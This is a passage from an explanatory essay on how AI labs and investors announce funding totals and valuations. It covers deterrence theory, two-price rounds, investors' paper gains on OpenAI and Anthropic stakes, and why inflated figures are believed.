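Here Δ is how much the attack raises the chance of bad results, g and b are the chances of further funding after good and bad results, G is the rival's gain if the newcomer closes, and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack raises the chance of bad results by 40 percentage points, and investors always renew funding after good results but only 25% of the time after bad ones. If the rival would gain $10 billion from the newcomer closing, it can profitably spend up to $3 billion on the attack. If investors instead promise to renew 75% of the time after bad results, the most it can profitably spend falls to $1 billion.

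The rival has to actually spend c, for example on price cuts. An announced sum does not enter the formula, although it could make investors expect an attack. The model also fits poorly with a lab that sells nothing yet, since it has no sales for a price war to hurt.

In Avinash Dixit's 1980 model of entry deterrence, too, the company has to spend real money, and it has to do so before a competitor decides whether to enter. A company that has already built a large factory can't get its money back, so it might as well run the factory at full capacity if a competitor appears. The competitor expects this to lower prices, and stays out if it couldn't recover its entry costs at those prices. A promise to build the factory is a much weaker deterrent, because the company may prefer to scale back once the competitor has entered.

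Anthropic owes cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so serving one more customer costs it little extra. These commitments work somewhat like Dixit's factory. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion spending pledge, which it soon scaled back, was closer to a promise to build one.

In theory, a product announcement alone can hurt rivals. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that announcing a product early can lead customers to wait for it instead of adopting a rival's, which may then never become popular. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao later argued that some software companies announced products they knew would be late in order to discourage competitors. A funding announcement could similarly make investors hold back. But investors have much more reason than software customers to check whether the threat is real, because an investor who passes up the next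 OpenAI could miss a fortune, while a customer who waits a few months for software loses little.

### What one startup's round does to others

The largest study of the question suggests that startups raise more after a competitor's big round. Chahine and Daher (2025), in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, compared each of 192,775 US venture funding rounds from 1980 to 2018 with the largest round in the same broad industry in the year before. When that largest round was bigger by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, other companies' rounds were about 5% to 7% larger, or roughly $1 million on an average round of $15 million.

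Chahine and Daher think that founders use the top round as a benchmark when they negotiate. The link between the top round and the size of other companies' rounds was stronger in busy funding markets, and it also held for companies raising money for the first time. Companies that shared a director or investor with the top company also tended to raise larger rounds, perhaps because these directors and investors pass on what they know about how the deal was done.

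The study can't rule out deterrence, because its data consist of completed rounds. A startup that investors turned away after a competitor's announcement would not appear in them. The results are also weak evidence about sums as large as OpenAI's, because Chahine and Daher capped extreme values. The median and upper-quartile top rounds in their data are both $256 million, which suggests that they counted many larger rounds as that amount.

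*Finance Beyond Funding*, a doctoral thesis (Fang, 2025), examines how "unicorns," private companies valued at more than $1 billion, affect other startups in the same city and line of business. Using data on 2,448 American startups from 2013 to 2019, Fang concludes that unicorns make it harder for these other startups to win backing from the most prestigious venture firms, which concentrate their money and attention on the leaders.

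Both findings could be right. After a competitor pulls ahead, fewer startups may attract top investors, and those that still raise money may ask for more.

Fang's evidence has its own weaknesses. The thesis compares startups with and without a nearby unicorn before and after the US tax reform of 2017, which made more money available for investment, so the measured effect may partly reflect how the reform changed investors' choices. Because a unicorn is defined by its valuation, Fang can't separate the effect of raising a large sum from the effect of having a successful product. The sample also leaves out startups that went bankrupt, were bought or went public, so it can't show whether unicorns make other startups more likely to fail.

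### China's group-buying companies

Some investors say openly that startups exaggerate their funding rounds to frighten competitors. William Bao Bean, a venture investor in Shanghai, called this "psychological warfare, China-style" in VentureBeat's *Source*, a report on the food delivery company Ele.me. He said that companies often "add a zero" to the amount raised, and that a competitor is terrified when a rival raises more than the competitor is worth.

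Chinese startups seem to have commonly exaggerated their funding. Custer (2015), in *China's start-ups are lying about their funding rounds*, reported a claim by the news site Tencent Tech that 80% of them lied about their rounds. Custer's outlet, Tech in Asia, checked companies that had listed in the United States, where they had to disclose how much they had raised. It found mistakes in Tencent Tech's work but also major discrepancies at several companies. Some of the errors came from journalists, not the startups.

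The group-buying companies of 2011, which sold discount vouchers for restaurants, cinemas and shops as Groupon did in America, offer a test of whether such figures work. One of them, 55tuan, announced a first major round that Primack (2011), in *二季度十大风险投资排行榜*, listed at $200 million, tied for the largest in a ranking of that quarter's venture deals. *VC-backed Wowo sets terms for USD66m NASDAQ IPO*, a 2015 trade report from AVCJ, says investors had put in $5 million in April and committed $50 million over the next three months. The announced figure was almost four times that documented total. Neither report explains why 55tuan gave the higher figure, and impressing merchants or future shareholders is as plausible a motive as scaring rivals.

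The reported funding of its competitor LaShou was much closer to the truth. In *Lashou.com Receives $110 Million in Series C Financing* (2011), the company boasted of an "Internet Miracle." Reports such as AVCJ's *VC-backed Lashou targets USD100m in US listing* put its total over three rounds at $166 million, while its SEC filing gave about $146 million, according to TechNode's *Meituan standing out of the huge crowd of Chinese group buy sites* (2014).

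A third company, Meituan, proved that it had cash. At a press conference in July 2011, its founder, Wang Xing, showed reporters a bank balance of about $62 million. That was less than a third of what 55tuan had announced but slightly more than 55tuan had actually raised. The display was credible because a company without the money could not easily have done the same. Such a message is called a costly signal. Accounts of the event do not describe it as a reply to 55tuan in particular.

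Sun (2015), writing in China Trade News, reports that Meituan's partners trusted it noticeably more afterwards. Schneider, in *Meituan's CEO Wang Xing at 40, Without Doubts*, paraphrases a Chinese profile that credits Wang's boasting about the money with scaring off competitors as well as reassuring customers. The profile was written eight years later about a famous winner, so its claim about competitors deserves some caution.

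Announced sums did not keep companies out of China's group-buying market. By Schneider's account, about 5,000 Groupon copies launched there around 2011, while the leaders were publicizing their funding rounds. Many competitors then ran out of money, which is enough to explain their failure even if the announcements intimidated no one. LaShou spent $50.5 million on advertising in the first half of 2011 and later suspended its plan to list in the United States. Meituan spent none of its investors' money on marketing until at least July 2012. TechNode reported that by the first half of 2014 Meituan had 56% of the market, while LaShou and 55tuan together had less than 10%.

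Ele.me's figures had no lasting deterrent effect either. The company said it had raised $630 million, but an anonymous investor whose firm was not part of the deal told VentureBeat that the total was under $400 million and would arrive in tranches. Ele.me insisted its figure was correct. Either way, Meituan kept competing in food delivery and had more than 60% of that market by 2019.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

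When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to fund five other companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). It therefore did not rely on the size of its funding alone to hold rivals back. Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were building their own large language models. The other two were the search companies Perplexity and Glean.

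The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) noted that OpenAI's request was not legally binding. OpenAI had leverage because more investors wanted shares than could get them. A person familiar with the deal, quoted in Windows Central's *As OpenAI begs for billions*, said that investors would get an allocation but were expected not to commit to competitors. This kind of pressure depends on how badly investors want the shares, so it would work just as well with a smaller round if demand exceeded supply.

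Investors had started to back competing AI companies. Sequoia Capital, for example, joined a $6 billion round for xAI in 2024, Mascarenhas reports in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*. Clark writes in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, and that it was once ordinary to ask them not to. OpenAI's request stood out because that custom had weakened.

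OpenAI also had reasons for the request that were unrelated to keeping money from its rivals. Investors often learn confidential information about the companies they back. They may also favor one company over another, as Leccese (2025) found in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, using data on technology startups from 2008 to 2021. When a venture firm backed a second startup in the same line of business, the first tended to do worse afterwards than startups that shared no investor with a competitor. The second raised at least 48% more than those startups, partly because investors chose better companies the second time, but Leccese concluded that investors also gave these companies more help. OpenAI probably had less to fear than the startups in the study, because it was already very large and needed little help from venture firms.

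The request had limited success at most. Six weeks later, Perplexity was reportedly in talks to raise about $500 million at a valuation of $8 billion, according to S&P Global (2024). Microsoft and Nvidia, which both took part in OpenAI's round, promised money to Anthropic the following year. Their promises are weak evidence about ordinary investors, because both companies also sell computing capacity. Some venture firms may have quietly complied by not investing in rivals, which would leave no public record.

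### Labs that left the frontier

In 2024, several well-funded startups stopped trying to build the most capable models. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Adept, which had raised more than $400 million to build AI agents, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and licensed its models. Fortune (2024) noted that Character.AI's decision to stop making its own models became public just as OpenAI announced its $6.6 billion round, and took the timing as a sign that few companies could still compete.

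OpenAI's round can't have driven these companies out, because all three had made their deals before it closed. The largest investment in OpenAI reported before then was Microsoft's in January 2023, widely reported as $10 billion. It didn't scare off Adept's and Inflection's investors, since both companies raised their largest rounds within the next five months. Later announcements, including Amazon's plan in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, may have made the next round harder to raise.

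The real costs were daunting enough. Inflection planned to install 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a commonly quoted price of $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $660 million, half of the company's 2023 funding round, not counting electricity or staff. Each new generation of models needed more computing power than the last. Adept said that continuing to build its own models would have meant spending much of its attention on fundraising.

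Rivals' actual spending did contribute to these costs. A startup that wants to match OpenAI's next model has to pay for roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses, whatever OpenAI has announced. Announced sums matter when investors use them to guess how much later models will cost. An inflated figure could then make a startup look hopeless a year or two before it is. But neither Inflection nor Adept blamed a rival's announcement when it explained its deal.

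The way these companies left also fits Telser's point that selling can be better than fighting. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had money and wanted researchers. The founders may have preferred well-paid jobs with plenty of computing capacity to another funding round, even if investors would have provided one.

### New labs with billion-dollar rounds

Investors have kept funding newcomers while the sums announced by the leaders have grown. SSI had no product but had already raised about $1 billion when OpenAI put the company on its list in October 2024. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first round in July 2025, less than four months after OpenAI announced funding of up to $40 billion.

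At the start of December 2026, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised a first round of $1.2 billion for a new company called Discovery Loop, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The company had hired 43 people. Investors backed it even though its round was about 1% of the $122 billion that OpenAI had announced eight months earlier.

These are also headline figures, and some of the money may arrive in installments. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that a huge announced sum keeps rivals from raising money. But the founders are among the best-known researchers in AI, and their backers may expect a larger company to buy the lab at a good price if it fails. A less famous team with an equally good plan might raise nothing, which would fit Fang's finding that prestigious investors concentrate on a few companies.

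Large rivals may also influence what newcomers try to build. Discovery Loop aims to speed up scientific progress, and SSI set out to develop superintelligence without first selling other products. Neither plan requires competing with ChatGPT for customers right away. The founders may have chosen these plans because of the leaders' money, but researchers who leave a large lab often do so because they want to work on something different.

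The price of computing may matter more to the next group of entrants than OpenAI's announcements. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI relayed a report from The Information that chip rental rates were falling as sellers tried to clear their server stocks. Amit Jain, who runs the startup Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for new labs that need large clusters of chips to train their own models. If more new labs start up as rental rates fall, even while the leaders announce ever larger funding rounds, that would be further evidence that costs had been the main barrier.

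## What do investors gain from a high headline valuation?

Investors who already own shares in an AI lab gain on paper whenever someone pays a higher price for new ones, even if the existing investors sell nothing and the buyer acquires only a small part of the company. A venture fund can then show better returns while raising its next fund, and a listed company such as Amazon can report a larger profit.

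These gains depend on the share price, not on how much funding the lab announces. Amazon's contingent $35 billion raised OpenAI's post-money valuation but did not raise the value of SoftBank's existing shares. Either the funding total or the share price can therefore be inflated without the other being inflated.

### How a new price revalues old shares

Investors record each holding in their accounts at a value called a mark. Accounting rules require venture funds to use fair value, which is the price the fund could get for its shares in an ordinary sale to an independent buyer on the date of the accounts. For a listed company, that is the market price. Shares in private companies seldom trade, so the latest funding round is usually the best evidence, and many funds simply use its price as the mark.

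Suppose a fund bought 10 million shares in a lab at $10 each, for $100 million. Two years later, new investors pay $30 each for 1 million new shares. The reported value of the fund's stake rises to $300 million, so a $30 million purchase by other investors has given it a $200 million gain. The fund has received no cash, and it might struggle to find buyers for all 10 million shares at $30.

US companies that are not investment funds can use a simpler rule to value private holdings. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent, says in its second-quarter report that it keeps such a stake at cost until the company it invested in sells identical or similar shares. Alphabet then adjusts the value up or down to match, and can allow for differences in the rights attached to the shares. Otherwise, it changes the figure only when it finds that the stake has lost value. A high price can therefore stay in the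 accounts until the next funding round, even if demand for AI shares weakens.

Venture firms benefit from high marks long before they sell their shares. They usually raise a new fund every few years, when most of the startups in the previous one are still private, so prospective investors have to judge the firm partly by its marks. The managers of the fund in the example can say it has tripled its money. Managers typically charge about 2% of a fund's size each year, so a new $1 billion fund brings in around $20 million a year whether or not the old marks prove right. Their share of the profits usually comes later, after the fund sells its shares.

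The venture investor Fred Wilson complained about the industry's fixation on valuations in AVC's *The Valuation Obsession*, but admitted that his own firm benefited "as much as anyone." Founders evidently push for high valuations too, since Wilson had heard them say that people would see them as failures if they raised money at a valuation below $1 billion.

### SoftBank's record profit

By March 31, 2026, SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $79.6 billion, according to Sharecast News' *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (2026). It had paid $32.4 billion of that investment in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's valuation rose from $260 billion to $730 billion over the same period, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). SoftBank's gain on OpenAI for the year was $42.1 billion (Quartz, 2026).

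The gain accounted for nearly all of SoftBank's profit. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) shows a gain of ¥6.64 trillion at its Vision Funds, which hold the OpenAI stake, and group pre-tax income of ¥6.13 trillion. Excluding both the funds' gain and the share of it that belonged to outside investors, the group would have roughly broken even. Its net profit was ¥5.0 trillion, the largest ever for a Japanese company, according to *SoftBank Group's FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record*.

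SoftBank helped set the price behind this profit by committing $30 billion to OpenAI's 2026 round, which valued the company at $730 billion. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, SoftBank's existing stake would have been worth about $54.5 billion, assuming OpenAI's share count barely changed. The new price therefore added about $25 billion to the stake's recorded value.

An investor that already owns shares has less reason to bargain over the price of new ones. Suppose OpenAI's shares were worth 10% less than the price in the round. SoftBank would overpay by $3 billion on its new $30 billion investment, but its older shares would appear in its accounts at $8 billion more than they were worth. The $3 billion is real money, though, and the $8 billion would disappear as soon as the price came down.

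This gives SoftBank a motive to overpay but doesn't show that it did. Amazon and Nvidia agreed to invest in the same round, though they had no comparable OpenAI stake to mark up. But they sell computing capacity and chips to OpenAI, so they had their own reasons to accept a high valuation.

A higher valuation of OpenAI also makes SoftBank look safer to its lenders. SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio compares its net debt with the value of what it owns, so a lower ratio is better. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* says that the ratio fell by one percentage point over the year, to 17.0%, and that net assets reached a record ¥40.1 trillion because of OpenAI and the chip designer Arm. By a rough calculation, the ratio would have been about 18.5%, slightly worse than the year before, if SoftBank had still valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

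But SoftBank must pay interest on the debt in cash, while its gains on OpenAI appear only when OpenAI's price rises. From July to September 2026, SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion, or about $7 billion. A year earlier, it had made ¥2.5 trillion thanks to OpenAI's rising value. Its financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, says SoftBank is counting on its holdings to gain more value than its debt costs.

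If OpenAI completes the new round it is discussing, SoftBank could record a gain of some $50 billion without selling a share. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the round would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. om.co estimated that SoftBank's full stake of about 13% was worth roughly $109 billion at the valuation OpenAI announced in February. At $1.25 trillion, it would be worth around $160 billion, less any dilution from the new shares.

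### Amazon's and Alphabet's gains on Anthropic

Amazon earned $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). That included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, compared with an operating profit of $27.5 billion from its retail and cloud businesses together. Most of the $53.4 billion came from its investments in Anthropic, which had raised its Series H in May. In one quarter, Amazon gained nearly three times the $18 billion it had put into Anthropic.

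In the next quarter, Amazon's operating profit rose to $28.1 billion, but its net profit fell by two-thirds to $20.7 billion (Amazon, 2026). Net profit was also slightly lower than a year earlier, mainly because the 2025 quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Someone judging Amazon's business by its net profit would have wrongly concluded that it had shrunk.

S&P Global analysts Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) warned that Amazon's unusually large second-quarter earnings "should be viewed in context" because of the Anthropic gain. Amazon's earnings release stated the size of the gain, which made it easy to account for. Amazon's shareholders gain little from the accounting entry itself. Their stake in Anthropic is valuable if the company can list at a price similar to the one behind the gain, and its fast-growing revenue gives some reason to think it can.

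Alphabet recorded an even larger sum, but only part of it came from Anthropic. Its second-quarter report shows a net gain of $99.0 billion on shares in other companies, of which $278 million came from shares it sold during the quarter. Fortune (2026) calculated that such gains provided $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share, and named Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX as the main sources.

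Alphabet reports $124.3 billion of private holdings under the simpler accounting rule, up from $64.1 billion six months before, and says they consist mainly of "our investment in a private company." Its table doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Anthropic, because Alphabet already counted its $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares as listed. Some of the quarter's gain on private companies may have come from SpaceX before its listing, so the $99.0 billion can't be divided reliably between Anthropic and SpaceX.

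Such gains can reverse quickly. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, and its net profit fell 24% from a year earlier even though its operating profit rose 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). SpaceX is a more likely cause than Alphabet's private stakes, because Alphabet has to revalue listed shares at the market price every quarter, while a private stake keeps its old valuation unless there is a new deal or a clear sign of trouble.

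### One price for unequal shares

A headline valuation can exceed what a company is worth even if the new investors paid a fair price. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which have protections that founders' and employees' common shares lack. A post-money valuation is the total number of shares multiplied by the price of the newest preferred shares, as if every share had the same protections.

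Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that make up 10% of a startup, giving it a headline valuation of $1 billion. When the startup is sold, the investor can either get the $100 million back before anyone else is paid or take 10% of the proceeds. If the startup sells for $3 billion, the investor takes 10%, and all shares receive the same amount. If it sells for only $300 million, the investor takes back $100 million, and the other shareholders, who own 90% of the company, split the remaining $200 million. Each of their shares then receives less than a quarter of what a preferred share does. Because a bad sale is always possible, common shares are worth less than preferred shares from the start.

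In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated how much this matters for 135 US unicorns. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and modeled how much each class would receive across a range of outcomes. They then calculated the total company value at which the newest shares were worth exactly what investors had paid for them.

The headline valuations of the 135 companies were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above it. At the average overvaluation, a startup with a $1 billion headline valuation would be worth about $680 million. Common shares were overvalued by 58%. At fair value, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion and were no longer unicorns.

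Some investors had much stronger protections than the right to their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a return in an IPO, and 24% had given them the right to block an IPO if the price was too low. In 32%, the newest investors ranked ahead of all others. A startup can use such terms to get a higher headline valuation without convincing anyone that it is worth more. An investor who would pay $8 a share without protection may pay $10 with it, and the press will report the valuation based on $10.

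The 48% figure is not a reliable estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic, because the study covers startups from before the current AI boom and the size of the gap depends on each company's contracts. Preferred shares also normally convert to common shares in an IPO, so most of their protections matter less as a listing approaches, and Anthropic has already filed for an IPO. The study is a better guide to younger AI startups, whose investors face a greater risk of a sale at a low price.

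Gornall and Strebulaev also assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for what they got. If enthusiasm for AI led those investors to overpay, the company is worth even less than the model's estimate.

### Rounds sold at two prices

Some AI startups raise their headline valuations more directly. They sell most of a round to a prestigious lead investor at a low price and the rest at a much higher price, then announce only the higher valuation.

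Serval, which makes an AI help desk for companies' IT departments, closed a deal with the venture firm Sequoia in December 2025 that valued it at less than $400 million. Days later, Serval announced a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. TechCrunch reported that the announced round was $75 million and described a similar deal at Aaru, which uses AI to simulate customers. Aaru's lead investor, Redpoint, invested a large part of its money at a $450 million valuation and a smaller part at $1 billion.

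Serval has not published how its $75 million was divided, so the split here is invented. Suppose the lead investor puts in $60 million at a post-money valuation of $400 million, and others put in $15 million at $1 billion. The example ignores the slight dilution of the lead investor's shares when the company issues shares to the others.

| | Invested | Valuation | Share of company | Value at the $1 billion price |
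|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investor | $60 million | $400 million | 15% | $150 million |
| Later investors | $15 million | $1 billion | 1.5% | $15 million |
| Whole round | $75 million | about $455 million, blended | 16.5% | $165 million |

The blended valuation is the total invested divided by the share of the company it bought, or $75 million divided by 16.5%. It is less than half the headline valuation. The lead investor can mark its $60 million at $150 million, a gain of $90 million within days, because other people invested $15 million at a higher price. It is doubtful that $150 million is fair value, because the lead would have to find buyers for ten times as many shares as the startup just sold at the higher price.

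The announcement may omit the lower price even when it mentions two instalments. Starcloud, a startup that wants to put data centers in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. In its press release, Starcloud said that the venture firm Benchmark had led the first instalment alone, but left out the valuation at which Benchmark had invested. That valuation was $250 million, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*.

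#### How common are these rounds?

Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures told Newcomer that about 25% of the deals he had recently seen had two valuations, and six other investors in young startups gave similar estimates. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, said the practice was rare. *The Illusion of the $1B Unicorn* (Lynch, 2026) cites an estimate by Carta, which manages share records for startups, of more than 20 such deals in the past 6 to 12 months. That would be a tiny share of all venture rounds. Moyer and the six others probably see unusually many such deals because they compete for the most popular AI startups.

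#### Are two prices justified?

Defenders of these deals argue that money from a famous firm is worth more to a startup than the same sum from an unknown one. The AngelList experiment, in which badges for top-tier investors drew more job applications, partly supports this. David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) found that when startups had offers from several venture firms, the most reputable firms bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. But Sequoia's discount at Serval was about 60%, and Benchmark's at Starcloud was 77%. Reputation may be worth more in today's market, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

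Timing and demand may explain some of the rest. According to TechCrunch, sought-after startups used to raise several rounds in quick succession at rising prices, and a two-price round combines two of these so that founders can get back to work. If the lead agreed its terms months before the others, it took more risk and deserved a lower price. Once it had invested, more firms may have wanted shares than the startup had available. Those firms pay extra because they have no other way to invest, and they can still make a large profit. If Serval is one day worth $10 billion, an investor who invested at the $1 billion valuation will have made almost ten times its money, before dilution.

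A lower price can also result from earlier funding. Lynch points out that startups often take early money in exchange for the right to buy shares at a discount in the next round, so some shares sell for less without anyone intending to mislead.

These arguments justify charging investors two prices, but not announcing only the higher one. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI training company Mercor, called the tactic "deceptive" because everyone pretends that the lead investor paid the higher price. Jason Shuman, an investor at Primary Ventures, told TechCrunch that a huge headline valuation can also scare other firms away from backing competitors. It could hardly have that effect if the startup also published the blended valuation.

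#### The cost of a high first number

A high headline valuation makes the startup's next round harder, because everyone expects it to be higher still. Suppose the company in the example does well and its value rises by half, from the blended $455 million to about $680 million. A new round at that price would still be a down round, one at a lower valuation than the last, because it is 32% below $1 billion. The lead's stake would be worth about $102 million, well above the $60 million it paid. The later investors' stake, which they bought for $15 million, would be worth about $10 million.

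Employees can lose the most. Some preferred shares carry anti-dilution rights, which give their owners extra shares if the company later raises money at a lower share price, leaving everyone else with a smaller stake. Lynch adds that employees who join after a two-price round may receive stock options at inflated prices. Lynch writes for EquityZen, a marketplace for private shares that benefits if investors distrust announced valuations, but the arithmetic is correct.

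### Do funds' own investors see through high marks?

Research on private funds suggests that some managers make their results look better when raising money. Tim Jenkinson, Miguel Sousa and Rüdiger Stucke studied funds held by CalPERS, California's public pension fund, in *How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (2013). The funds' valuations were usually conservative, but they rose while a firm was raising its next fund and gradually fell back afterwards.

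Venture firms also delay bad news. In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* (2018), Indraneel Chakraborty and Michael Ewens found that firms wrote off about twice as many failed investments after closing a new fund, when its investors had already committed their money, as they did before.

Exaggeration does not seem to work very well, however. *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Gregory Brown, Oleg Gredil and Steven Kaplan, 2019) found that some poorly performing firms inflated their returns while raising money, but they were less likely to raise another fund. The best performers tended to understate their values, perhaps because they could raise money easily and wanted to avoid later disappointments.

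These studies mostly concern holdings that managers value at their own discretion. A fund that owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic has less freedom to choose a value, since its investors can compare it with the price in a widely reported round. A two-price round gives the lead investor more freedom to report a high value, because it can point to a real sale at the higher price. But funds commonly tell their investors what they paid for each holding. A pension fund that sees a $60 million purchase valued at $150 million a few weeks later can ask why, while a job applicant or competitor has usually seen only the startup's "$1 billion" valuation.

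## Why are inflated figures believed, and what limits them?

Everyone who follows AI, including competitors and job applicants who can't ask to see the contracts, knows that labs gain from large figures. They should therefore be as suspicious of a funding announcement as of any other advertisement. In theory, readers could correct for exaggeration if they knew roughly how much to expect, but the share of cash in these announcements varies enormously and labs seldom disclose it right away. US law punishes false statements to investors, but a company may announce "up to $100 billion" if that is accurate, even if most readers forget that the figure is a maximum.

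### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing just by sending it, whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such a message can still be informative. In its hypothetical example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. The easy job would bore a worker named Sally if she is very able, and the demanding job would be too stressful for her if she isn't. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her.

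Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whether or not she is very able. She will claim to be very able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. A lab that talks to suppliers about its funding is in a similar position, because it wants them to think it is rich whether or not it is.

A costly signal is more credible because a weaker sender could not afford it. A lab that pays for computing capacity in advance shows that it had the cash, much as Meituan did by disclosing its bank balance.

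Funding announcements fall between the two. Exaggerating has few immediate consequences, but it may bring lawsuits or embarrassment later. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models this middle ground with penalties that grow with the size of the lie. With no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk, and with very large penalties, people come close to telling the truth. In between, almost everyone overstates and listeners allow for it, so anyone who told the plain truth would seem weaker than they are.

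### Exaggeration that fools nobody

If every lab announces three times the cash it has, and everyone knows this, listeners can divide a $90 billion announcement by three and correctly conclude that the lab has $30 billion. But if one lab instead announces its true $30 billion, listeners will conclude that it has $10 billion, so even an honest lab has to exaggerate for them to estimate its cash correctly.

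Economists call this signal jamming. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) uses the idea to explain why managers of listed companies sacrifice good investments to raise this year's profit. Investors use current profit to predict later profits. A manager can raise it at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors can't see how much of the profit came from such cuts, so they assume a normal amount and subtract it. They would subtract the same amount if a manager made no such cuts, and the company's share price would then be too low.

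In Stein's model, managers keep shifting profit forward until

c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here b is the profit shifted into this year, and c′(b) is what one more dollar of it costs the company next year. r is the return investors require, π is the share of their stock that managers sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current profit when they predict later profits. If managers sell no stock, the right side is 1 + r and they shift no profit. If r is 10%, managers sell 10% of their stock and α is 0.2, the right side is about 1.47. Managers then give up as much as $1.47 next year for an extra dollar today, although at a 10% return a dollar today is worth only $1.10 next year.

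Investors aren't fooled when managers inflate profits by cutting investments, but the company still loses those investments. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers would be better off if they all stopped, but if investors then took profits at face value, each manager would be tempted to start again.

The formula suggests that companies will exaggerate most when π and α are both high. Stein treats a company that must soon sell new shares as having a high π, and AI labs raise money constantly. A high α matters because a company gains little by inflating a number that investors ignore. Stein noted that a startup has less reason to inflate its current profit, which is a poor guide to its future. Mature companies inflate profits because people look at them, and labs that lose money may inflate their funding totals and valuations for the same reason.

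Exaggerating a valuation can hurt a startup, which may have to give new investors stronger protections or face a harder next round. Including a contingent commitment in a funding total does much less harm to the company. If labs respond to this difference, funding totals should be more exaggerated than share prices.

Stein's investors also know how much to subtract, but readers of AI news usually don't. Soon after OpenAI announced its 2026 round, it had received between 23% and 30% of the headline figure, so dividing that figure by three would have given roughly the right amount. But Anthropic's prospectus suggested that it still held about 93% of all the money it had raised. Dividing that total by three would have understated what it held by almost two-thirds.

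### Do people discount promises correctly?

People can adjust for exaggeration quite well in a simple setting. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one player had $10 to divide with a partner and first sent a non-binding promise. The partner could refuse to play, and each then received $2. In some sessions, two players competed for the same partner.

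In the laboratory, competition raised the average promise from $4.90 to $5.90 but hardly changed how much players gave or how much their partners expected. Partners learned to read a promise of $6 as they would have read $5 without competition. But the partners knew that every promise was non-binding and how many people were competing. A reader who sees "$122 billion" has to find out which parts are binding before adjusting the figure.

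In the stock market, experienced investors seem less likely to take biased advice at face value. Analysts often work for banks that do business with the companies they rate, which gives them a reason to be generous. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large traders, mostly institutions, didn't trade unusually after "buy" recommendations and sold after "hold" recommendations. Small traders bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold." They also trusted analysts with these business ties as much as those without, and their trades did badly. Most readers of AI headlines are probably closer to the small traders.

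Founders and investors may also know to discount inflated funding figures, while the general public does not. In 2015 the Chinese investor Xu Xiaoping called phony funding numbers "a new kind of tacit understanding in the industry," according to Custer. VentureBeat described how a single Chinese outlet would pick up a leaked figure and others would then spread it with little checking.

#### How "up to" disappears

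Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI shows that an announcement can mislead even when it is clearly worded. Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, pointed out that the original press release contained all the necessary warnings. Many people still understood it as a $100 billion deal, and four months passed before the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled.

Malik blames a news business that rewards speed over accuracy. By the time anyone asks whether a deal will close, the headlines have appeared and the share price has moved. He also thinks people overreacted to the Journal's story, so a late correction may lead people who believed a figure too readily to doubt it too much.

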